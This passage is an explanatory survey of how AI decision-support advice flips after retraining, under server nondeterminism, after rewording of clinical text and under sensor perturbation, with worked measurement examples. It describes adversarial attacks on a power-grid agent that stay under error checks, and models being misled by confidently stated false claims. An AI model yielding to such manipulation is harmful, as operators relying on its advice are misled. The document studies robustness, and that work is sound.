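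The paper says that ambiguity tends to exceed churn, so predictions are more sensitive to a change of model than to a change of data. This held after small updates, but after large ones the standard networks had more churn than ambiguity on two of the three datasets. The number of ambiguous cases is therefore not a safe upper limit on how many predictions will change.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also tested networks that estimate their own uncertainty. These networks had more ambiguous cases than the standard networks, between 10% and 14%, and more churn after the large update. Their uncertainty estimates helped identify which of their own predictions would flip, but did not work well for the standard networks' predictions. The team also proves that two models from the same random training procedure have the same expected churn against any later model, so without further information there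 is no reason to prefer one random seed to another.

### When the advice is a ranked list

Some systems give the operator a ranked list instead of a single action, and retraining can rearrange the list. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) tests how small a change in the training data can cause this. The researchers used systems that predict a user's next choice from earlier ones, such as songs played on LastFM or places visited on Foursquare. They trained a model, deleted one randomly chosen interaction by one user, trained it again with the same seed, and compared the lists the two versions gave every user.

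The study's main measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the top item of two lists, then the top two, the top three and so on, giving more weight to the top ranks. Identical lists score 1 and two randomly shuffled lists score about 0.5. On the Foursquare data, with 192,602 visits by 2,106 people, deleting one visit reduced the average overlap to between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the model. A deletion hardly changed average accuracy; the score for how high the correct next item ranked changed by less than 0.001 for all four models.

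Oh and colleagues give two reasons why retraining a recommender after deleting one interaction can change its recommendations on an unchanged case. First, the deletion changes one adjustment of the weights, which changes the starting point for every later adjustment, and the differences grow as training continues. Second, training rewards the model only for placing the user's actual next choice near the top, so the order of the other items can change without any loss of accuracy.

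The timing of the deleted interaction mattered, as the first explanation predicts. For one model, deleting a random user's first interaction reduced the overlap to 0.86, while deleting a random user's last interaction reduced it only to 0.96. The researchers then built a method to find the most disruptive interaction. It links each interaction to the next one by the same user and the next one involving the same item, then selects the interaction whose links lead to the most later interactions. Deleting that interaction reduced the overlap to 0.67. Replacing its item with the least popular one in the dataset reduced the overlap to 0.52, nearly as low as random shuffling would.

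Both runs used the same seed, so random training choices cannot explain the difference. But deleting the visit may have changed the course of training much as a new seed would, whatever the visit contained. Fixing the seed makes a training run repeatable, but it does not keep the advice stable, because the data will be different at the next update. The users who already received the least accurate recommendations also had the least stable ones. If the same were true of a system that ranks treatments, a transcription error in one patient's record could change the order of treatments for another, especially if the model already served that other patient badly.

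A later method by the same group reduces the problem by training the model to keep its ranked lists. In *FINEST*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024) start with a trained model and save its ranked list for every training example. They then train it for 50 more rounds. In each round they disturb a random 1% of the interactions, by deleting them, replacing them or inserting new ones, while still training the model to predict the next choice. They also add a penalty when an item does not score at least 0.1 higher than the item just below it in the saved list. For example, if the third item scores 0.45 and the fourth has risen to 0.50, the penalty is 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.15. A similar penalty applies when an item from further down enters or nearly enters the top group.

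On the LastFM data, deleting 0.1% of interactions at random left one standard model with an overlap of 0.75, and the extra training raised this to 0.92. By a simpler measure, a user's old and new top-ten lists shared roughly four items before the extra training and about eight after it. Other models improved less, one from 0.75 to 0.84. Accuracy rose slightly for all three models on this dataset, which the researchers attribute to the variety that the disturbed data added. The extra training took 9.7 hours on a dataset with 2.6 million users.

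However, the saved lists include the old model's mistakes. Oh and colleagues found that too heavy a penalty can make the predictions less accurate. A model that keeps its lists when a few records are wrong may also keep them when people's habits have changed. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) propose retraining a recommender and measuring how well it retains old patterns (stability) and how quickly it picks up new ones (plasticity). Preliminary results for three types of algorithm on data from the book site GoodReads suggest a possible trade-off between the two.

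A list of recommendations can also change without retraining. In *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026), one system selects candidate products and another model ranks them. Presenting the same candidates to the ranking model in a different order substantially changed the quality of individual users' lists, although the average across users did not change significantly. Repeated runs with the same input order gave stable results, so the changes appear to come from that order rather than from randomness in the model.

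### Ways to keep the new version close to the old one

Besides choosing a simpler model, developers can average several models, train the new model partly on the old one's outputs, or keep both versions and combine them. In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) compared all of these on image, text and tabular data. They counted only negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, because these contradict what users have learned about when to rely on the system.

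Developers can reduce this variation by averaging several models. They train, say, seven networks with different seeds and use the mean of their scores. If the networks' random deviations are independent, the typical deviation of the mean is smaller by a factor of the square root of seven, or about 2.6. A patient's score that would vary by 0.05 from one network to the next would then vary by about 0.02 from one group of seven to the next. Averaging cannot remove variation that all seven networks share because they learned from the same records. Negative flips showed this kind of limit in a test on photographs of faces, falling from 12.5% with single models to 7.1% with three and 5.5% with seven, then levelling off at about 5.0%, even with seventeen. Earlier research that Adam and colleagues cite found that much of the benefit comes from the averaged model's higher accuracy, not from its steadiness.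 Seven networks cost seven times as much to train and run. The old version must also be an average, so the method comes too late for a hospital that has already installed a single model.

**Training on the old model's outputs.** A model normally learns to match a target equal to the actual outcome, 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 if not. In this method, called distillation, the new model's target is a weighted average of that outcome and the old model's score. Suppose the old score has a weight of 0.4, the patient deteriorated, and her old score was 0.90. The target is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.96. If her old score had wrongly been 0.10, the target would be 0.64, so the new model would learn part of the old mistake. A larger weight reduces churn further, but the new model then learns less from new data. Milani Fard and colleagues introduced the general idea in 2016, and Jiang and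 colleagues later showed that it is equivalent to minimising error subject to a limit on churn. Distillation is the cheapest of the three methods to operate, because the hospital runs only the new model.

Distillation works less well than hoped because training is unsteady. A network can match the old model's correct answer at one stage of training and lose it at the next. Earlier work found that of 50,000 images in a standard dataset, only about 15,000 stayed correctly classified after a network first got them right. Adam and colleagues traced part of this to conflicts between cases, since a weight change that reduces the average error can increase the error on a particular case. In a small experiment with 1,000 images, they forced every weight change to help all the cases at once, and many, but not all, of the negative flips during training disappeared.

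Adam and colleagues propose training the new model without restriction, keeping the old one, and choosing between their answers case by case. Their rule adopts the new model's answer only if the new model has both higher confidence at the end of training and higher average confidence in its answer over the course of training. Suppose the old model recommends waiting with a confidence of 0.62 and the new one recommends a call with 0.58. The system continues to recommend waiting. If the new model's confidence is 0.80, and its average over training is also higher than the old model's, the system recommends the call. The rule cannot add a negative flip (a case the old model got right and the updated system gets wrong), because whenever it overrides the new model it gives the old model's answer. In another variant, a small additional network learns to produce a final answer from both models' outputs,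 and distillation from the old model keeps that answer close to the old model's.

The table shows the percentage of test cases with a negative flip. Every method in it was about as accurate as ordinary retraining.

| Task | Ordinary retraining | Distillation | Average of seven | Confidence rule | Additional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in small images (CIFAR10) | 6.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
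| Faces (FairFace) | 12.5 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Income from census data (Adult) | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 6.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Combining the versions did best on all four tasks, and it works with a model that is already in use. It runs two models for every prediction, compared with one for distillation and seven for averaging. The confidence rule discards some of the new model's corrections because it returns to the old answer whenever the evidence is mixed. Adam and colleagues found that it lost about as many corrections as it avoided mistakes, so accuracy held up.

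These results date from 2023 and come from benchmark datasets. Hospital use would differ in at least two ways. The experiments assume that the old and new records come from the same population. If a new treatment has changed which patients deteriorate, the old model may be wrong with high confidence, and a rule that favours it would block warranted changes. The experiments also cover only one update. At the next update, the advice nurses remember will have come from the first two versions combined, so preserving it exactly would mean keeping both and adding a third. A hospital that updates its model every few months would soon have to decide which old versions to retire, and each retirement could cause flips.

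## How steady is the advice of language models?

A hospital that never updates its language model can still get changing advice from it. A nurse may get different recommendations when she asks exactly the same question twice, and rewording her description of a patient can also change the recommendation. Engineers can remove almost all of the variation in answers to identical questions, but the model then responds somewhat more slowly. The effect of wording comes from what the model has learned, and no setting removes it.

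### Identical questions, different answers

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much chance matters. If the only candidates are "call" and "wait", and the score for "call" is higher by *g*, then

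*P*(call) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*g*/*T*)).

With a lead of 0.2 and a temperature of 1, the probability of "call" is 0.55, so two nurses who ask the same question get different advice about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). At a temperature of 0.1, the probability rises to 0.88, and the nurses get different advice 21% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so random sampling causes no flips.

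In practice, replies vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010.

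The order of addition varies with the size of the batch, which is the group of requests that the server handles together. The software divides long sums among the graphics processor's cores in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size, and a different division means a different order. The nurse's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A common alternative explanation is that the cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. The lab argues that this is not the cause when a language model writes a reply. When it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor, the results were identical to the last digit.

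These tiny rounding differences change the chosen token only when the two best candidates are almost tied. But a long reply has many tokens at which a near-tie can occur, and once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. To see how often this happens, the lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

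Since no reply made up more than 7.8% of the total, two replies picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time. This figure counts any difference in text, including the two versions of Feynman's birthplace, which are both correct. It is therefore not a flip rate, and the experiment gives no estimate of how often server load reverses a recommendation. That rate probably depends on the format of the reply. A model that must start with "yes" or "no" can flip only if those two tokens are nearly equally probable, whereas a model that reasons for several paragraphs before giving its advice may reach a different conclusion because of one changed word near the beginning.

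The lab's remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In one step, the usual software might split a sum of 1,000 items into four parts of 250, or into a different number of parts if the server is more or less busy. The modified software always splits it into three parts of 256 and one of 232, so the order of addition stays the same. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time to produce 1,000 short replies rose from 26 seconds to 42. The lab had not put much work into speed, and the extra time may well shrink. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, built on the same method.

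A hospital that runs its own model can install such software, but one that sends its questions to a company's server depends on the company to install it. Even with it installed, replies can change when the company moves to a different processor or a new version of the software, because either may add numbers in a different order.

### The same patient in different words

A language model's input is the wording itself, so adding "really" or "maybe" changes the scores of the tokens that follow, just as a low reading from a blood pressure cuff changes a risk score. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes are large enough to reverse advice on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care and where. They started from 1,954 cases, including patients' posts on a Reddit medical forum, messages to cancer clinics, and descriptions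 of patients from medical examinations. Rewritten versions brought the total to 6,232 scenarios.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite each case in up to four ways. One rewrite swapped the patient's gender and another removed it, after a filter excluded cases where gender matters medically, such as pregnancy. A "colourful" rewrite added words like "really" and "very" to the patient's own account, and an "uncertain" one added words like "maybe" and "I think". These last two rewrites covered only the forum posts and the clinic messages, because the examination cases contain no text in the patient's voice.

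For each scenario, the reader answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they need a test, a referral or another medical resource. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience gave 7,356 annotations on a subset of the scenarios. Three physicians read each version, and nobody read two versions of the same case. The majority answer on the original version counted as correct for every version. Five language models gave 226,191 responses, and each model's answer was the majority of three runs.

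| | Accuracy on original cases | Average change after rewriting, where the physicians' majority stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

Accuracy on the original cases poorly predicted steadiness. Qwen2.5 was about as accurate as the physicians on those cases, but not after the wording changed. MedGemma, a model made for medicine, changed its answers least but was the least accurate on the original cases. A program that always gave the most common answer to each question would never have changed its answers, and it would have been right about 84% of the time, more often than either MedGemma or DeepSeek-R1.

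Tone affected GPT-4o more than gender did. Its accuracy fell by 10.11 points under the colourful rewrite and by an average of 3.4 points under the two gender rewrites. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by more than 12 points under every rewrite. The rewrites led models to recommend more care in some cases and less in others. One patient wrote about stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and all five models recommended a test or other resource only after the rewrite made the message more hesitant. Another patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. When a rewrite described this as "some difficulty" and made the closing question more tentative, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit and tests. The physicians' majority answers were the same for both versions of each message.

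MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men on the question about visits. Something about the cases other than the word "female" probably explains much of this gap. After the researchers swapped the genders in the text, the model was still 5.5 points less accurate on the patients who had originally been women and were now described as men.

### How much the triage study can show

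The physicians also became less accurate under the colourful rewrite, by about five points on the two sets of cases where it applied. Some of that fall comes from how accuracy was scored. On an original case, each physician's answer was one of the three votes that decided the correct answer, so physicians were scored partly against their own votes. Different physicians read the rewritten version, and their answers did not count as votes, so their accuracy would tend to be a little lower even if the wording had no effect on them. The models never voted, so this does not explain their loss of accuracy.

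A more serious problem is that a rewrite might change the medical picture. Someone who "really" hurts may need care more than someone who hurts, in which case a change in advice would be warranted. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority gave the same answer to both versions. The table shows the resulting changes. This restriction removed between 9% and 27% of the cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. The physicians' +0.8 is not good evidence that they are steady, since the researchers chose these cases because the physicians had been steady on them. The comparison can still show that models changed their advice where a panel of doctors did not.

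It also shows that part of the original effect was not purely stylistic. On the restricted cases, GPT-4o lost an average of 5.4 points over the three questions under the colourful rewrite, about half the 10.11 points it lost on the full set. (The −3.6 in the table is smaller because it also includes the gender rewrites.) Averaged over all four rewrites, DeepSeek-R1 still lost 14.2 points and Qwen2.5 lost 13.0, which a few ambiguous rewrites could hardly explain.

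None of these figures is a flip rate, and a fall in accuracy can understate the number of flips because flips in opposite directions cancel. In 197 cases, the physicians' majority judgment on whether a visit was needed stayed the same after the colourful rewrite. GPT-4o was right on 187 of the originals (94.9%) and 171 of the rewrites (86.8%). If no wrong answer became right, 16 recommendations flipped. If all ten wrong answers became right, 26 correct ones must have become wrong, for a total of 36 flips. GPT-4o's flip rate was therefore between 8% and 18%.

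The limits on the flip rate are much wider for a less accurate model. On the same question and rewrite, MedGemma's accuracy went from 72.4% to 73.0%, but its flip rate could have been anything from under 1% to about 55%. The table therefore shows only that MedGemma's corrections and new mistakes roughly balanced, not that its advice was steady.

The majority vote over three runs also makes the models look steadier than they would to a nurse who asks once. Suppose a model recommends a visit in 90% of its runs. Two single replies would disagree 18% of the time, but two majority votes of three would disagree only about 5% of the time. The researchers also ran four of the models at a temperature of 0.1, and DeepSeek-R1 with no random sampling. These choices are sensible for isolating the effect of wording, since they remove most of the sampling noise, but a nurse using an ordinary chatbot would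 see variation from both wording and sampling.

The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones were in use by late 2026. On questions with a clear answer, higher accuracy would limit how often a newer model can change its answer when the wording changes. A model that is right 97% of the time under both wordings can change its answer in at most 6% of cases. But GPT-4o matched the physicians on the original cases and still lost accuracy when the tone changed, so a hospital would have to test a newer model on reworded cases before assuming it is steady.

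### When the readers change more than the models

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives a less one-sided comparison of people and models. The researchers asked 36 medical students and four older models the same three questions, using 800 versions of clinical cases. Besides changing gender and style, they had GPT-4 turn examination cases into simulated doctor-patient conversations, then into summaries of what the patient said.

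The students changed their recommendations on the machine-written versions about 20 percentage points more often than the models did. With summaries, the students recommended over 30% more home care and about 20% fewer tests and other resources. The researchers suggest that the rewritten versions may have lost or played down important details, in which case the students were right to change their answers and the models' steadiness was a fault. Alternatively, they suggest, models may be better than people at interpreting text written by a model.

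For gender and style, the study concludes that the models were less steady than the students. The evidence is weaker than in the later study because of how the researchers measured steadiness. They used mutual information, which measures how much the answer to one version of a case reveals about the answer to the other. This works if a reader gives a mixture of answers, but a model that recommends a test for every patient scores zero, the lowest possible value, even though its answer never changes. The models in this study recommended home care for almost nobody and tests for almost everybody, so they would have scored low however steady they were.

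The researchers had good reason to choose mutual information, however, because average recommendation rates hide individual changes that cancel out. For the conversations and summaries, they counted changed answers directly, which avoids both problems.

Operators also include colleagues' opinions in their questions, and how firmly they state them can affect the model's answer. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, added to examination questions a false claim that other physicians had rejected the correct answer. The models made more errors when told that the physicians had "ruled out" the answer than when told that they thought it "might not be" right. This difference in wording had a larger effect than the physicians' stated experience or whether the prompt described the model as an assistant or an expert.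 GPT-4o was the most easily misled of the eight models, while some smaller open models changed little.

This tests more than wording, because a colleague's opinion is information and a confident opinion is usually stronger evidence than a doubtful one. A model that ignored it entirely would be steadier but would miss good advice. However, a nurse who has already made up her mind may phrase the question so that the model agrees with her, and then treat its answer as independent confirmation.

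### What the practical remedies fix

Hospitals can apply several remedies without retraining the model. The table shows which causes of flips each of them reduces.

| Remedy | Random sampling | Server load | Wording | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero or a fixed seed | Yes | No | No | Hides near-ties |
| Software with a fixed order of addition | No | Yes | No | Slower replies |
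| Majority vote over repeated queries | Partly | Partly | No | Pays for every query |
| Structured input form | No | No | Partly | Loses what the form omits |
| Standard rewording before the query | No | No | Partly | May lose or alter facts |

A fixed seed makes the software use the same random numbers for every query, so an identical question gets the same reply as long as server load does not interfere. Rewording the question can still change the advice. Suppose the seed produces 0.52, and the software chooses "call" whenever that number is below the probability of "call". With the nurse's first wording, the probability is 0.55, so the advice is to call. With her second wording, it is 0.50, so the same seed produces "wait".

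Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero can be harmful if the hospital does nothing else. When a model is split 55 to 45 between two actions, asking it twice has about an even chance of revealing the split. With the randomness switched off, the nurse gets the same action every time, and the advice looks as settled as if the model were split 99 to 1. Repeatability still helps an investigator reconstruct why the system gave a particular piece of advice.

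Repeating the query and taking a vote keeps that information, because the software can record how the votes divided. But voting helps least when the advice is least stable. If a model recommends a call in 90% of runs, a vote of eleven almost never flips. If it does so in 70% of runs, two single replies disagree 42% of the time and two votes of eleven disagree 14% of the time. At 55%, voting reduces the disagreement only from 50% to 46%, despite requiring eleven times the computation. Repeating one wording also does not correct for the effect of that wording. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 had their large falls in accuracy even though the researchers took a vote of three. Voting across several wordings would address that. This resembles randomized smoothing, which takes the majority answer over many noisy copies of one input.

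With a structured form, the nurse enters the patient's age, symptoms, readings and test results in separate fields instead of writing a message, so the patient's tone has little opportunity to influence the advice. Lim and colleagues recommend structured prompts, and the triage results offer some indirect support. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender, GPT-4o lost about five points on the forum posts and clinic messages but only one or two on the two sets of standardised cases. However, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 15 points on both the forum posts and the standardised cases, so a structured format does not make every model's advice stable. The sets also contain different kinds of medical problem, which could explain part of the difference in GPT-4o's results.

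A form leaves out any information it has no field for. Lim and colleagues also tested the effect of removing one category of information at a time from the questions. On the standard licensing-exam questions, accuracy fell most without the physical examination or the laboratory results. On a harder set, it fell most without the patient's account of the symptoms, which is also the hardest part to fit into fields. A form that requires the nurse to choose between "mild" and "moderate" pain also creates a new boundary, and two nurses may place the same patient on different sides of it.

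Another approach is to let the nurse or patient write freely and have a language model turn the message into a neutral summary for the advising model. If two versions of a message produce the same summary, the advising model receives the same input both times, so the difference in wording cannot change its advice. But summaries that differ by even a few words can still lead to different advice, and the summarising model adds its own variation from sampling and server load.

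The summaries in *The MedPerturb Dataset* give reason for caution. If they did lose details, the students judged the patient less worrying while the models' advice changed little. A hospital that judged the rewording step only by how steady the final advice became could miss such a loss. It would need a clinician to compare a sample of the summaries with the original messages, paying particular attention to words that look like mere tone. For example, "the worst headache of my life" sounds like colourful language but is a recognised warning sign of bleeding around the brain.

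## How is output instability measured?

Most of the work in measuring a flip rate is making pairs of cases that should get the same advice. If the two versions differ in a way the tester did not intend, or if the change calls for different advice, the flip rate measures something other than instability.

### Making a fair pair

The tester first holds everything constant except the change under test: the model version, the threshold, the moment in the patient's record and, for a language model, the temperature. The tester can estimate the effect of anything that cannot be held constant, such as server load, by running the unchanged case twice. If a language model gives contradictory answers to 8% of questions when they are repeated word for word and 12% when they are reworded, the rewording accounts for only about four percentage points.

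The next step is to choose perturbations that the system will meet in use. A draft standard on statistical testing, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), makes this the first step in assessing robustness. Under the standard, developers should describe the type and strength of each perturbation and justify the choice. They can find perturbations by listing what might vary in the intended use, or by tracing failures in the field back to their causes. A hospital would probably want both methods, because staff can easily think of a badly fitted blood pressure cuff, but only the fault log shows how large the resulting errors usually are.

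The draft also requires testing each perturbation separately where possible, and testing meaningful combinations, because several small errors can together push a score over the threshold.

Clinicians then check that the perturbation leaves the right action unchanged. For a numerical reading, they can approve a range in advance, for example by agreeing that a cuff error of 3 millimetres of mercury never matters on its own. They have to check text case by case, as physicians did in the triage benchmark by reading the reworded messages. A clinician who sees both versions side by side may notice the edit and give the same answer to be consistent. Having different clinicians read each version avoids this, but then some of the differences in their answers come from the clinicians rather than the edit.

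Dropping every case on which the clinicians disagree makes the measured flip rate lower than the rate on the ward, because those cases are often near the threshold, where most flips occur. It is better to report the disputed cases separately.

### Counting and weighing the flips

The tester compares the recommendations in each pair, not the scores, and reports a separate flip rate for each type of perturbation, because a single overall rate would depend on how many pairs of each type were included. For variation between retrained models, the equivalent measure is Miller and Blume's rate, which is calculated for each patient over pairs of models.

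A plain flip rate counts all flips equally, even though some are more serious than others. For example, in 1,000 comparisons, system A might flip 40 times, always between "check again in ten minutes" and "check again in twenty", while system B flips 10 times, always from "call the team" to "wait" for patients who need the team. If clinicians give the first kind of flip a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 9, A's weighted total is 40 and B's is 90, so B scores worse despite flipping a quarter as often. The clinicians should choose the weights before they see the results, and the report should still include the plain rate, since another hospital may prefer different weights.

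The last step is to measure how often human experts contradict themselves. The tester gives a clinician the same case twice, several weeks apart and mixed in with other cases, and counts the changed answers. Half of the repeats should contain the perturbation, so that the clinician faces the same test as the system. The triage benchmark cannot provide this figure because each physician read only one version of a case. Disagreement between two clinicians cannot provide it either, because it includes stable differences of opinion as well as inconsistency.

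A human baseline helps show whether a 5% flip rate is unusual, but not whether it is acceptable. A nurse who would answer differently next month still decides only once today, whereas a monitoring system repeats its advice every five minutes.

### A test on a simulated power grid

Tjhay and colleagues applied several of these measures to an AI that manages overloaded lines. They used a 14-bus grid, a small standard test network with 14 connection points, and averaged the results over 35 simulated episodes. Each episode could last up to 28 days (8,064 five-minute steps). The AI was a published baseline agent for this simulator, and its actions took effect without a dispatcher who could reject them.

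The random perturbations were the simulated sensor faults described earlier. The researchers varied the chance of a new fault beginning at each step from 20% to 100%. Since a fault lasts six steps on average, about one fault was active at a time at the lowest setting and about six at the highest. The gradient-based method was the coordinated shift of up to 10% described earlier, which the researchers calculated by raising and lowering each reading slightly and measuring how the AI's score changed. The learned method used reinforcement learning to learn when and how to interfere. It could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, make changes of up to 10% that steered the AI towards a chosen action, or do nothing.

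The first measure is the number of changed actions per 1,000 steps. The researchers use a rate because some disturbances caused the grid to fail early. The last column shows this rate as the average time between changed actions.

| Perturbation | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Similarity of the changed action to the original | Average time between changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 6.1 | 0.005 | 13.7 hours |
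| Random, 40% | 14.8 | 0.005 | 5.6 hours |
| Random, 60% | 19.3 | 0.005 | 4.3 hours |
| Random, 80% | 26.6 | 0.004 | 3.1 hours |
| Random, 100% | 33.7 | 0.004 | 2.5 hours |
| Gradient-based | 1.7 | 0.240 | 50 hours |
| Learned | 53.4 | 0.025 | 1.6 hours |

Under random faults, the number of changed actions rose roughly in proportion to the number of faults. The gradient-based method changed the fewest actions, even though it disturbed every reading at every step. This is probably because it could change each reading by at most 10%, a limit the researchers chose because a grid's own error checks can miss changes of that size. Random faults and the learned method can both wipe out a reading entirely, so the results do not show that a learned attack is better than a gradient-based one of equal strength. Because a flip rate depends on the perturbations as well as the system, it means little if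 the report does not describe the perturbations.

The similarity score measures how much two actions have in common. Let *a* and *b* be the number of settings that each action changes, *s* the number of identical changes, and *n* the number of near-identical ones, such as moving the same line to a different busbar (one of the conductors that join lines inside a substation). The first half of the score is

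*C* = ½ (*s* + *n*/2) (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

The second half, *V*, is the average of the share of the first action's substations that the second also affects and the share of the second's that the first also affects. The score is the mean of *C* and *V*. If, at the same substation, one action moves line 1 to busbar 1 and line 4 to busbar 2, and another moves both lines to busbar 1, then *s* = 1, *n* = 1, *C* = 0.75 and *V* = 1, so the score is 0.875. The score is 1 for identical actions and 0 for actions at different substations.

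An average of 0.005 means that nearly all the changed actions under random faults had nothing in common with the originals. But the average may exaggerate the difference. The AI can also choose to do nothing, which makes *a* or *b* zero and leaves the formula undefined. Tjhay and colleagues give no rule for this case. If they counted such pairs as zero, a low average could simply mean that the AI often acted when it would otherwise have waited.

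The score also doesn't measure the consequences of an action. Two actions at different substations may relieve the same line equally well, and two nearly identical actions may have opposite effects. In one episode with learned perturbations, a large departure from the undisturbed grid disappeared in about 20 steps, whereas a later, smaller one lasted about 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours. To weight flips by consequence, a tester has to simulate each action's effect on the grid.

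### How total reward hides flips

Total reward, the usual measure of a policy's performance, shows little of this. With random faults, the AI kept more than 90% of its normal total reward at every setting except the highest. At the 20% setting, the grid also survived about 95% as long as usual.

Total reward stays high partly because the AI collects reward at every step, and even at the highest setting only 33.7 steps in 1,000 had a changed action. If every step is worth the same and a changed action loses all the reward for its own step but none from later steps, the total falls by only 3.4%. Later actions can also correct earlier ones, which keeps the reward up but gives the operator two actions to deal with instead of none.

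The researchers therefore also divided the total reward by the number of steps at which the AI acted. Under random faults, this reward per action fell well below normal because the AI acted more often to earn about the same reward. For example, an AI that earns 1,000 points with 50 actions has a reward per action of 20. If faults make it take 95 actions to earn 950 points, its reward per action falls by half, to 10, although its total falls by only 5%. A dispatcher would have almost twice as many recommendations to consider, and each switching operation may have its own cost.

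Under the gradient-based method, reward per action rose above 120% of normal, which the researchers take as a sign of resilience. It does show that the AI earned its reward with fewer actions. But the measure can rise because a disturbance suppresses recommendations, and one would have to examine the individual steps to know whether the missing actions were needed. The learned method had a clearly harmful effect, as total reward, survival time and reward per action all fell below 30% of normal.

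The paper does not make clear whether the researchers counted changed actions by giving the AI clean and disturbed data from the same grid at each step or by comparing two separate runs. In separate runs, the first changed action leaves the two grids in different states, so some later differences may be correct responses to those states. A tester can avoid this problem by giving the AI both versions of the data at each step, recording both actions and carrying out only one.

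The study also ranks the readings by how often disturbing them changed the action. Power-line flows and the load at one substation ranked highest, so an operator would know which sensors to protect or duplicate first. The project behind the study, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, has since extended the approach to railways and air traffic. CORDIS's report of the same name lists 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios.

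### Counting changes over time

Paired tests don't show what a nurse sees during a shift, when the patient, the readings and the advice can all change. For that, a hospital can use the log of recommendations. Three measures are useful:

- Switches per hour: the number of times the recommendation differs from the previous one, divided by the hours of monitoring.
- Time between switches: how long each recommendation lasts before the next change.
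- Reversals within a window: the number of times the system changes its recommendation and then returns to the earlier one within a set time, such as 15 minutes.

The table shows two invented patients over twelve readings, five minutes apart, with W for "wait" and C for "call".

| | Recommendations | Switches | Time between switches | Reversals within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | W W W C W W W W W C C C | 3 | 5 and 25 minutes | 1 |
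| Patient 2 | W W W C C C C W W W W C | 3 | 20 and 20 minutes | 0 |

Both patients have three switches, but only Patient 1 has a call that the system withdrew almost immediately. The time window for counting such reversals should depend on how long the recommended action takes. If the response team takes ten minutes to arrive, a reversal within that time means the team reaches the bedside after the system has stopped recommending the call.

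The number of switches also depends on how often the system updates. If noise puts one reading in ten on the wrong side of the threshold, and the errors are independent, two successive readings disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). At that same error rate, a system that takes a reading every five minutes switches about twice an hour, while one that takes hourly readings switches once every five or six hours.

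The time between switches is harder to measure at the end of the record, where a spell may be cut off. Patient 2's last "call" had lasted less than five minutes when observation stopped, but it might have continued for hours. Leaving out unfinished spells makes advice look less steady than it is, because long spells are the most likely to be unfinished. Treating them as if they ended with the record also makes advice look less steady. Standard survival analysis, which statisticians developed for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, avoids both errors.

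### Separating warranted changes from the rest

None of these measures over time distinguishes a warranted change from noise. For example, a patient's oxygen level may really fall when a mask slips and recover when the nurse refits it five minutes later. Both of the system's changes are then warranted, but the log still records a reversal.

One solution is to have experts label the record. At each point, they choose the right action using only the data available at the time, without seeing the system's advice. A switch is warranted if the experts' answer changes in the same direction at about the same time. The labels also show warranted changes that the system missed or made late, which a count of switches cannot do. A hospital that counted only unwarranted switches would give the best score to a system that always recommends waiting. But expert labels are expensive, and the experts' inconsistency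 limits how precisely they can identify an unwarranted switch.

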